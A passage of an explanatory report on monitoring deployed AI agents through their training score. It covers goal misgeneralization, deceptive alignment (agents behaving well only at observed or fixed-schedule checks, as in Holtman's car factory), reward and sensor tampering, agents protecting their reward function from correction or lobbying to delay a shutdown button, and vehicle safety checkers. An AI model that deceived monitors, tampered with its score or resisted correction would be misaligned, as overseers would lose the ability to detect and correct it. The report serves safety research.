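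The researchers trained agents in three small grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one world, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. In another world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

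The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. A program keeps choosing such levels, so an agent that ignores the cheese soon gets many mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original mazes distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. The most flexible version, given the exact best score for each level, worked in all three worlds even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels did so.

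Regret would also be a better quantity to monitor than the raw score, though nobody seems to have tried it on these agents. Some test levels cannot be solved. An agent that scores 0 on them has a very low score but no regret, so a regret monitor would not halt it. However, calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable score, which is difficult to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues either computed it exactly with a search algorithm or estimated it from the agent's highest previous score on that level. The estimate failed in a task with keys and chests because the agent seldom did well enough by chance to show what was possible, and one regret-based method did worse there than ordinary training. A monitor in deployment would often have no earlier attempts at the same level on which to base an estimate.

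Developers can sometimes find a wrong goal before release by reading the agent's policy. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy is a decision tree that a person can follow. The agent learned to cross a room where the goal and a strip of lava never moved, and the tree showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. Tests with moved goals and lava confirmed this, but the agent got stuck in them, which is closer to incompetence than to competent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries more generally to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how developers trained it. The study covers more than 100 training set-ups and tests each in over 250 environments.

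### When the reward falls, and when it rises

The score would have been a much better warning for an agent that Shah and colleagues studied in a three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at first, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner anyway and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

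The agent received its past rewards as an input but didn't use them to change course, which is a good argument for having a separate component act on them. One penalty would not justify an alarm, because even an ideal agent might follow the partner into a wrong sphere before it started to explore, but three in a row would be strong evidence that something was wrong. Halting the agent would help immediately, since Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing would usually earn 0 or 1, while following the bad partner earns a large negative score. The harm builds up in small steps that the objective penalises, which is the case Holtman had in mind.

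Tree Gridworld, another of their environments, shows the opposite. An agent earns 1 point for every tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that holds at most 10 trees. When n trees are left, the chance that a new one appears in a time step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

with a minimum of one in a million. This is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.17 with three and 0.09 with one. With no trees left, a new one takes a million steps on average. The best long-term strategy is to leave most of the trees standing.

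The agent learns as it goes, with no separate deployment. At first it chops so poorly that any improvement always increases its reward. Its average reward climbs to a peak, and then it cuts down every tree in most copies of the environment. It then gets almost no reward for a long period before it learns to harvest sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never grow back.

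A monitor that halted the agent when its score was low would have been useless here, because the score was highest just before the collapse. Suppose an agent chops a tree every second step, scoring 0.5 points per step. Trees grow back at no more than 0.3 per step, so the stock shrinks by at least 0.2 per step on average and ten trees last at most about 50 steps. Until the trees run out, the agent scores better than any sustainable strategy could. The monitor would halt it only after that, when halting no longer helps.

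An upper limit on the score would have worked better. An agent can't earn more than 0.3 points per step for long without using up the trees, so a score that stays above this rate is a warning. But setting the limit requires knowing how fast the trees regrow, and someone who knows that would probably monitor the number of trees instead.

The other demonstrations by the two groups vary in how much the true reward would reveal.

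| Task | Training | Test | What the agent did | What the true reward would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner | No points, after the usual time for reaching the cheese |
| Maze with a yellow line (Langosco and colleagues) | Points for reaching the line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem, in 89% of 102 runs | Nothing definite, because neither object is a yellow line |
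| Keys and chests (Langosco and colleagues) | Points for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest | Points that arrive late, and sometimes a chest left closed |
| Apples, shields and monsters (Shah and colleagues) | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone | Fewer apples than possible, but perhaps no fall |
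| Arithmetic by a language model (Shah and colleagues) | Ten examples in the prompt, each with two unknown values | No unknown values | Asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" | Nothing, if only the final answer counts |

In the yellow-line maze, a program could easily check for yellow lines, but it would return 0 whatever the agent did. Someone would have to decide whether the intended goal was the colour or the shape, because the training reward doesn't specify which.

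The monster task shows a problem with taking thresholds from training. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys a monster on contact. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible, but later the monsters are often all gone and shields have no use. The agent then wastes time collecting shields, but it also stops losing points to monsters. Its score per step may be as high as it ever was in training, and a threshold based on the 25-step training episodes would then never trigger.

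Shah and colleagues recommend that developers monitor a model in deployment to detect goal misgeneralization, "ideally before it becomes catastrophic". They don't specify what the monitor should measure, and they point out that someone still has to change or retrain the model after the monitor detects a problem. They also warn that they built many of their examples deliberately, so the examples are poor evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

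### Agents that ask for help

If an agent becomes uncertain in unfamiliar situations, its uncertainty might give warning earlier than its score does. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and the expert chose the next action whenever a signal passed a threshold.

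Five of the signals measured how unsure the agent was about its action, for example by the probability it assigned to its most likely action. The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training, much as Holtman proposed for scores. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of the values seen in training, the agent asked for help in about 20% of time steps.

All five signals improved the agent's results, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, even though the coin's position in the middle of the level was the real difference from training. The requests at the wall came at about the same point as the first useful evidence from the score, so measuring uncertainty gained little or no time.

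The researchers then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region containing the training observations and measures how far each new observation lies from the centre. It did only slightly better than the action signals when applied to the raw picture, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It worked clearly better on the agent's internal representation of the picture. The agent now asked for help throughout the level, but the requests had no visible connection to the coin.

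With the same number of requests, an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than agents using the action signals and about as well as one using the anomaly detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. This result should make people cautious about any alarm that developers have compared only with having no alarm. It doesn't carry over directly to halting, because a random halt only stops the work and doesn't supply an expert's action.

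To find out how much better a signal could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels, which developers normally could not do. At every step, each controller chose between the agent and the expert. Both did far better than all the other methods, and better than the expert alone. The controller that received the picture chose the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received the agent's internal representation chose the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to do so near ledges, where coins often were.

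The agent probably doesn't represent the coin internally, because during training it could earn every point without distinguishing the coin from the wall. If so, no signal based on the agent's uncertainty can warn that it is about to miss the coin. A monitor that computes the true reward can detect the miss, because its code reads the coin's position from the game, but only after the miss has happened.

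Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They call the problem learning to yield and request control. An agent has to decide at each step whether to act or let an expert act, although it had no expert during training. Each step by the expert has a cost:

score for the step = reward − α × R̄

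Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses, and R̄ is the expert's average reward per action when working alone. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each step the expert takes lowers the score by 0.1 points, so handing the expert the whole task would leave 5 points.

The researchers compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. Random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Signals from the agent's action probabilities did better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. When the researchers trained controllers on the test conditions, adding the raw observations improved the results in 15. Most of the shifts in this benchmark make a task harder or less familiar instead of separating two goals, so the results are more about recognising difficulty than about wrong goals.

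Danesh and colleagues' method for choosing thresholds could be useful for a monitor of the score. Developers need examples of bad behaviour to test an alarm, but before release they have only an agent that behaves well. The researchers trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and used the finished agent as the expert. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks. Methods that used this procedure did best in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in deployment, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weak copy. The weak copy also fails because it is incompetent, so a threshold that catches its failures might miss a competent agent with the wrong goal.

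### Predicting the score before acting

Where nobody can write the model that a shield needs, a critic could evaluate actions before the agent takes them. It estimates

Q(s, a) = E[r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …]

for an agent that takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. Training a critic takes many recorded steps. Suppose that one step led from state s to state s′ with reward r, and that the agent's next action was a′. The training program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards

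r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

The critic's estimates become accurate first for steps just before a reward, then for earlier steps. A monitor can veto any action whose estimated value is below a threshold and use the best remaining action or a fallback instead. If r is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, the critic estimates the risk of an accident, and the monitor vetoes actions whose estimated risk is above a limit. Agents can also use predictions to decide when to ask for help. According to Trinh and colleagues, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained agents to do this when they predicted that a state or action might be irreversible.

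Langosco and colleagues measured what the critic in CoinRun had learned. The critic helped to train the agent, and it estimates the value of a state, not of particular actions. Training used a discount factor γ of 0.999, so if the agent is certain to reach the coin in n steps, the correct value is 10 × 0.999ⁿ, or about 9.7 at 35 steps. Once an agent that only moves right has passed the coin, the correct value is close to zero.

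The researchers gave the critic 950 pictures from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, so a monitor that used this critic to veto actions would presumably have let the agent jump over the coin.

The cause is the same as for the agent. In the training levels the coin is always beside the wall, so the data can't distinguish a critic that values being near the wall from one that values being near the coin. This critic also shared most of its network with the agent, but the same ambiguity would arise with a separate network trained on the same levels.

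The agent and the critic learned different things. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. A monitor that watched for a drop in the critic's estimate might therefore have raised an alarm, but for the wrong reason and long after the agent had passed the coin.

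Developers could train the critic on levels with moved coins, and it would then probably learn to value the coin. But an agent trained on those levels would also learn to go for the coin, so there would be less need for a critic. A separate critic is more useful if its training can include situations that the agent's did not, for example because retraining the agent is expensive or the new data arrived after release. The critic can't help with situations that nobody thought to include.

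Shah and colleagues discuss another approach, which is to keep many functions that fit the training data and defer to a person when they disagree. A monitor could apply this by training several critics and allowing an action only if all of them accept it. But critics trained in the same way may all learn to assign high value to the wall. If they are different enough to disagree often, the monitor may halt the agent too often. Shah and colleagues likewise warn that requiring unanimity can be too conservative.

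ACE, Armstrong and colleagues' method, deliberately looks for different explanations. It compared the training levels with unlabelled pictures from 50 levels with moved coins, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the wall and one for reaching the coin. A person could then choose between the rewards by choosing between two pictures. Without this help, an agent that pursued the average of both rewards got the coin in 65.42% of levels. A monitor could similarly use the two candidates, and ask a person whenever they gave the agent's next action very different scores. The results are encouraging but not strong evidence, because they come from a company's tests of its own unpublished algorithm in one game.

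In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used feedback from the language model GPT-4 to continue training an agent that had learned to look for cheese near the top right corner of a maze. GPT-4 read descriptions of the agent's runs, and in 80% of queries it pointed out that the cheese and its position could not be told apart. The researchers then collected 158 runs in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and GPT-4 judged which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for the last part of the agent's training.

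In training, the cheese could appear only within a set area of the maze, and the size of that area varied between experiments. The new reward led to better results in unfamiliar mazes than the ordinary reward for seven sizes, and matched it for three others. It didn't help when the cheese had always been in the same place. These agents all earned the maximum average score of 10 in training regardless of how they did in the test, so a high training score was not evidence that an agent had learned the right goal.

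This reward model might miss many failures if used as a monitor. When it clearly preferred one run of a pair, GPT-4 agreed in at least 95% of cases, but the reward model identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 on pairs of finished runs, not how often the reward model would detect a failure. Nobody used the reward model to stop an agent during a run.

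In a game, a monitor could avoid relying on learned predictions by copying the current state, running the agent ahead in the copy for a few hundred steps, and computing the true reward there. In CoinRun, this would reveal in advance that the agent was going to miss the coin. This method requires an exact copy of the environment, so it would not work for driving on a real road.

Where no exact copy exists, the true score can at least show that the critic is inaccurate. In CoinRun, a value of 9.9 implies that the coin is about ten steps away, if the agent is sure to reach it. If the critic keeps giving such values at the far wall for 100 steps and the agent scores no points, the critic's predictions are wrong and the monitor should stop using them. This comparison needs no hand-picked time limit, but it detects the error only after the agent has passed the coin.

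## Systems that take the monitor into account

The CoinRun agents behaved the same way whether or not anyone computed their score, so a low score was good evidence of the wrong goal. A system that can predict the monitor's reaction is harder to judge. If a low score leads to a halt that would keep the system from its goal, avoiding low scores helps it reach that goal, whatever the goal is.

An alarm is less useful when the system takes the monitor into account. Clumsiness and hard conditions still cause low scores just as often, but a wrong goal causes fewer, so a larger share of alarms cause false halts. A long period without alarms is also weaker evidence that the system has the right goal.

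### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for an extreme form of this. The system has learned the wrong goal, but it also models the training objective and the fact that training will modify it if it scores badly. Because a modification might change its goal, the system protects that goal by scoring well, acting as if it were pursuing the training objective.

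The paper's toy example is a robot on a 3-by-3 grid that starts in the bottom left corner. The training objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's learned goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, training can modify the robot only after the first two, and the robot knows all this. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training doesn't change its goal, and it can go to B in the other three.

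Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The learned goal extends beyond the next modification. Otherwise the system has no reason to influence what training does to it, and it pursues its own goal at once.
- The system can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no reason to give up anything in the current episode.
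- The system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually. Otherwise it gains nothing by behaving well for a time.

To meet the second condition, a system could learn about its objective either through training, if that knowledge improved its score, or from its inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology shares might receive data about current AI methods and infer its own situation from them. The third condition depends on what the system expects, so a system that wrongly believes the threat has gone can also meet it.

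A run-time monitor affects the third condition. Suppose a monitor halts the robot after any deployed episode in which it goes to B. The robot then reaches B only once, whether it goes there in the first episode or waits until the third, so behaving well in training no longer gives it an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues list differences that could let a system infer that training is over, one of which is that developers can correct errors before deployment but not afterwards. A monitor with a working fallback removes part of that difference, so it could discourage deception as well as detect failures, provided that the system expects the monitor to keep working.

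When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how likely training was to produce such a system, and they called their analysis speculative. They supported the possibility by arguing that once a system scores well for strategic reasons, training has little further effect on its goal. A reason to doubt it is that such a system uses computation to look for chances to pursue a different goal, while a system with the right goal could use that computation for the task.

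### The car factory

Holtman considered this a definite possibility if nothing constrained the training process, and in 2019 he built an example using the simulator from his *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). In the simulator, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent doesn't learn. It predicts the results of its actions perfectly because it can run a copy of the simulated world.

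At each step the agent builds a petrol car or an electric car. The training objective assigns 1 to an electric car and 0.5 to a petrol car. The agent's learned goal assigns 1 to a petrol car and 0 to an electric car. An overseer observes every nth action, and if the agent is building a petrol car, the overseer reprograms it to prefer electric cars. The agent knows this and chooses its actions to maximise its original goal, with later cars counting for less.

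In the traces below, p is a petrol car, e is an electric car, and capitals mark observed actions. The last column is Holtman's total for the learned goal. The averages use the values of the training objective and follow from the traces.

| n | Actions | Petrol cars | Average score, all steps | Average score, observed steps | Learned-goal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | pppppppppEpppppppppEppppp | 23 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 87,585 |
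| 5 | ppppEppppEppppEppppEppppP | 21 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 78,737 |
| 2 | pEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpPe | 13 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 49,314 |
| 1 | PEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEE | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 10,000 |

The totals fit a value of 10,000 for a petrol car at the first step and 10% less at each later step.

With n = 10, the overseer observes steps 10 and 20. Building an electric car at step 10 means the agent makes one fewer petrol car, but building a petrol car there would prevent it from making any more. So it builds electric cars at both checks and petrol cars at every other step. The observed record is perfect, although the true average is 0.54, close to the worst possible value of 0.5.

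With n = 5, the agent does the same at the first four checks. The fifth check is on the last step, when the agent has nothing left to lose from being reprogrammed, so it builds a petrol car.

With n = 2, the agent alternates until the last check, at step 24. Taking a petrol car at that point is worth 1 and leads to an electric car at step 25. Waiting would give it a petrol car at step 25, worth only 0.9, so it takes the petrol car immediately. Two steps earlier, waiting was better because it led to two petrol cars, worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

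With n = 1, the overseer observes every action, so the agent can build only one petrol car before its goal changes. Because later cars count for less, it builds that car at the first step. The overseer then reprograms it, and the other 24 cars are electric. Holtman noted that this case involves no deception. The agent still takes one bad action, because the overseer reacts only after the agent has acted.

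Holtman concluded that the third condition of Hubinger and colleagues, that the system expects the threat of modification to end eventually, isn't strictly necessary. In the factory the threat never ends, but it is intermittent, which is enough to make deception worthwhile.

The result supports continuous monitoring, which Holtman proposed for the training score. Where that is impractical, unpredictable checks are better than checks on a fixed schedule. Suppose the overseer observes each step with a probability of one in ten, and the agent can't tell when it is being observed. Building an electric car then protects the agent only for that step, so with the same discounting, the agent's best plan is to build petrol cars from the start. On average it would build about nine petrol cars in 25 steps, compared with 23 when the overseer observes every tenth step.

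Continuous observation limits the agent to one bad action, but the agent still chooses when to take it. In the factory, waiting has no benefit. But if one action at step 11 were worth 20 petrol cars to the agent, its value at the first step would be 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7, and the agent would build electric cars for ten steps with a perfect score before taking it. If that action were catastrophic, the monitor would give no warning.

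The simulation has other limits. Holtman wrote the agent by hand, so the simulation shows how a capable system with this goal would behave, but not that training would produce one. He also says he had not fully tested the modified code in every corner case. Finally, the overseer reprogrammed the agent instead of halting it. The agent's goal gives no value to electric cars or to an idle factory, so it would presumably make the same choices before either intervention. The difference matters to the factory's owner, who with n = 1 gets 24 electric cars from reprogramming and none from halting.

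*Trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* describes an informal experiment with a trained network that partly addresses the first limit. An agent moves on a grid, and training rewards it for moving up while staying close to a diagonal line. Training covers only the area up to height 5, and in this setup people lose control of the agent at height 6. In two of 20 runs with different random seeds, the agent was deceptively aligned, staying near the line while people had control and leaving it afterwards. It was mostly or fully aligned in 11 runs, and in the other seven it was obviously misaligned or did not get very high.

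These figures come from a second version, after the author found a bug that had made misbehaviour more likely. The author described the design as improvised and unrealistic, and a reader found it hard to tell which parts the network had learned. The example also shows that any alarm can come too late. A monitor would detect a falling score as soon as the agent left the line, but by then nobody could stop the agent.

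### Training has already raised the score

Even if a system never deceives anyone, a high score from a monitor that uses its training objective is almost no evidence about the system's goal when the situation resembles training. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, so every finished system scores well in such situations, whatever its goal.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a wrong goal after a high score = odds before × P(high score | wrong goal) / P(high score | right goal)

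In situations like those of training, an episode is almost certain to be good whether the system's goal is right or wrong, so a good episode hardly changes the odds that the goal is wrong. If developers start with a 10% probability that the goal is wrong, that probability is still about 10% after 1,000 good episodes.

The score can be very informative in new situations. The CoinRun agent with the wrong goal got 59% of the moved coins, and a healthy agent might get 95%. If an agent gets ten moved coins in a row, the probability that it has the wrong goal drops from 10% to about 0.1%. But the test can't distinguish a healthy agent from one that collects every coin because it expects to be halted otherwise.

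Hubinger and colleagues compare deceptive alignment with what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with different goals breaks the statistical link between a measure and what it stands for. Developers who set a threshold from training scores rely on such a link.

A score is better evidence if it played no part in training. The AI Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates this with two ways of looking for a French speaker. One is to ask passers-by to translate a phrase until somebody can. The other is to put up a poster offering a large cash prize for saying a certain sentence in French. The next passer-by then looks up the translation with ChatGPT, so success no longer indicates that the person speaks French. Training on a test is like putting up the poster, while holding the test back until training is over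 is like asking passers-by.

The post also considers an objection. If only 1% of systems are aligned, and an aligned system is only twice as likely as a misaligned one to pass the test, then a pass raises the probability of alignment only from 1% to about 2%. A pass on a held-back score is therefore strong evidence of alignment only if aligned systems are much more likely than misaligned ones to pass.

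A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures related to alignment, and that how well developers can measure alignment depends on what they leave out of training. For a self-driving car, developers could train on most of the reward terms and keep one for the monitor. This departs from Holtman's proposal, and the car might drive worse because it wasn't trained on every term.

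The advantage also fades if developers retrain the system after every alarm and release whichever version triggers none, because they are then using the held-back score to select the system. Hubinger and colleagues warn that modifying a system after bad behaviour could improve its planning until it "no longer makes detectable mistakes", without correcting its goal.

### Tampering with the score

A system could also keep its measured score high by influencing the measurement instead of behaving well. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms of this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reward-function tampering, the agent inappropriately influences the function that computes the reward, for example through the function's code or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent changes the information that reaches the function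 but not the function itself. Neither includes exploiting a badly designed function, such as the dust-counting reward, which a cleaning robot could earn by scattering dust and sweeping it up again.

The analysis uses causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from the agent's actions to whatever they can affect. Three paths lead from an action to the reward:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
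- action → link between the world and the sensor readings → readings → reward

Designers want the agent to increase its reward only by doing the intended task, not by tampering with the reward process. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. A causal diagram can rule out such goals, because an agent has no incentive to influence anything that has no causal path to its reward. If a path exists, the diagram shows only that tampering might increase the agent's reward.

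Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first form with a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward is

R = d × (number of diamonds) + k × (number of rocks)

The user intends each diamond in the goal area to earn a reward of d = 1 and each rock k = −1. The initial values wrongly reward rocks, but visiting the user corrects them. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both values to 1 and collects all the diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the altered function gives 3, while the intended one gives −1. A monitor that read the altered function would therefore register excellent performance.

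These results concern agents that maximise the reward they observe while they are in use. Everitt and colleagues say that they address only outer alignment. A system with a different learned goal may place no value on a high score for its own sake. But once a low score triggers a halt, the monitor creates a new path:

action → score → halt or no halt → later states of the world → learned goal

If a low score triggers a fallback that stops the system, keeping the score high helps with almost any goal the system can pursue only while it is running. This incentive comes from the fallback, so a monitor that only logged scores, without anyone using the log to intervene, would not create it.

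In the same paper, a hypothetical car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. A monitor that read only the receiver would record a successful trip. The natural fix is to add independent sensors. Wheel sensors would show that the car had not moved, and a monitor that compared them with the receiver would detect the conflict.

Giving the monitor its own sensors helps against faults and mistakes, but it has a drawback if the agent can tamper with them. When the agent and the reward function share the same observations, an agent that falsifies them also loses information it needs to act. Everitt and colleagues point out that separate observations remove this deterrent. For a system capable of tampering, the monitor's sensors must therefore also be out of its reach.

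Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that no one has tampered with them. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that readings during training are coherent because they reflect a coherent world, while readings after tampering could be coherent because someone designed them to look that way. ARC has looked for training methods that use this difference in causes to detect tampering. Detection would then require determining why the readings look good, which a monitor cannot do from the score alone.

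People can also be part of the measurement or the fallback. In the original version of Holtman's factory, people eventually decide to end petrol-car production and press a button that makes petrol cars unprofitable for the agent. The agent can spend part of its capacity on lobbying. In Holtman's simulations, an agent without a special safety layer used any lobbying power it had to delay the button press. A fallback that depends on a person's decision can be similarly vulnerable.

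The most direct defence is to isolate the monitor, so that the system can't change its code or affect its sensors. Schneider's guarantees for monitors that halt a system assume this kind of protection. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering.

In one such design, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by that measure from changing the function. If the agent also considers how a change would affect its later actions, it may protect the current function even from the user's corrections. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though the function would never change, it neither seeks nor resists correction and ends up collecting diamonds. These designs could reduce the risk of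 tampering, but they assume that the agent pursues the objective its designers gave it. Inner misalignment breaks that assumption, so isolation still matters for Holtman's monitor.

### Systems that do not adjust to being observed

Many misaligned systems don't reason about monitoring. The agents that misgeneralized in the earlier experiments showed no sign of it, so a low score is still useful evidence about similar systems.

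A system can behave differently when nobody is watching, even if it doesn't reason about why. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test of this called the absent supervisor. An agent can take a shortcut across a square that carries a penalty of 30 only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. An agent trained on this reward can learn to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away, because that earns more reward. The paper compares this with diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

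*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a similar test for AI agents. When no supervisor is present, the shortcut earns a visible reward of 47, but its true value is 17 once the penalty is included. A monitor that computed the visible reward would overrate the shortcut, as the agent does, so the monitor's score has to include the penalty even when no supervisor is present.

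Training can also avoid teaching a system the difference between being supervised and unsupervised. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from human feedback with the supervisor present and received no signal connected with the supervisor leaving. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent kept its best policy in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four it ran into a wall, which shows incompetence rather than an attempt to exploit the supervisor's absence. The result is encouraging, but the agent was very simple and its environment very small.

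Limited systems are also easier to keep away from their monitors. In his paper on corrigibility, Holtman wrote that a self-driving car can often have a physical off switch that nothing under the car's control can damage or block. He considered it hard to protect a switch this way from an advanced, general system that can gain control of new equipment, including any sufficiently advanced one with an internet connection. Researchers have already observed language models gaming their scores, so developers of agents built on them have less reason to assume that the agents will ignore the monitor.

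## Autonomous vehicles in service

Holtman's first example was a self-driving car that stops when its score becomes very low. Waymo now runs more than 3,000 driverless cars, and US authorities have published detailed accounts of failures in its cars and in those of Uber and Cruise. From what the companies have disclosed about their designs, none of these cars computed its training objective on the road. But the accounts show how each car detected danger and what fallback it had, both of which would have been available to Holtman's monitor.

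### A driver and a checker

Engineers often want to use software that performs well but that nobody can verify. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed pairing such software with a simpler, trustworthy controller and switching between the two, a design known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes the combined system as keeping the safety of the simpler controller while gaining the features of the unverified software.

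Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, treat Simplex as one form of run-time assurance, in which an internal monitor acts when it detects that the system has violated a property. In a car, it could work like this:

1. A neural network proposes how to steer and brake for the next moment.
2. A decision module checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the car follows the network's proposal. If not, the simple controller takes over and, for example, brakes in its lane.

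The decision module treats the network as a black box, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Holtman's monitor has the same advantage. But the decision module, like a shield, checks whether the vehicle still has a safe response available, which you can't tell from a score of past driving.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. In a robotaxi, a single false alarm would then end normal service until someone intervened. Returning control to the network requires a rule for when that is safe, and a network that caused one alarm may soon cause another.

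### What Waymo checks on board

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate validation layer in the car that verifies the trajectories the driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as "a hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. The layer itself uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not the small, verifiable component that Sha had in mind.

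Waymo's layer checks limits and laws before the car moves, which avoids the delay in Holtman's proposal. However, Waymo doesn't describe the layer as computing the training objective.

Another component, which Waymo calls the Critic, is much closer to Holtman's score. It evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking, which is roughly the range of the reward terms in Gigaflow. During training in simulation, the Critic helps to provide the rewards and penalties from which the driving model learns. After deployment, it analyses logs from the millions of miles that the cars drive each week and flags bad driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the model on them, tests the new version in simulation and releases it. (Waymo's Critic judges driving, whereas a critic in the sense used so far predicts the future score of a proposed action.)

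Waymo therefore scores its deployed cars with something close to a training signal, but it uses the results for retraining, not to stop the car. One likely reason is that some driving is easier to judge afterwards. For example, hard braking can look bad until a reviewer finds in the log that a child was behind a parked van. Another likely reason is the car's limited computing power. Waymo says its largest models are too big to run in its vehicles, so it has to derive smaller ones from them.

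It is hard to tell how independent these checks are. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, which also produces signals for validating trajectories. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework", but models with a common origin may also share blind spots. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended the more elaborate design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. That is a good reason to have a checker, but outsiders can't judge how well this one works without figures for how often the layer intervenes and how often it is wrong to do so.

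### A following distance that warns before a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules precise enough for a checker to apply. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can avoid every accident, because others may crash into it, so they aimed for a car that never causes one. Their first rule is not to hit anyone from behind.

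To follow this rule, a car must keep enough distance to stop in time even in a reasonable worst case. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the car in front. In the worst case:

- the front car brakes at the highest rate that the rule allows for, b_lead;
- the rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and accelerates at a rate a while it does so;
- the rear car then brakes at the lowest rate it can be relied on to achieve, b_own, until it stops.

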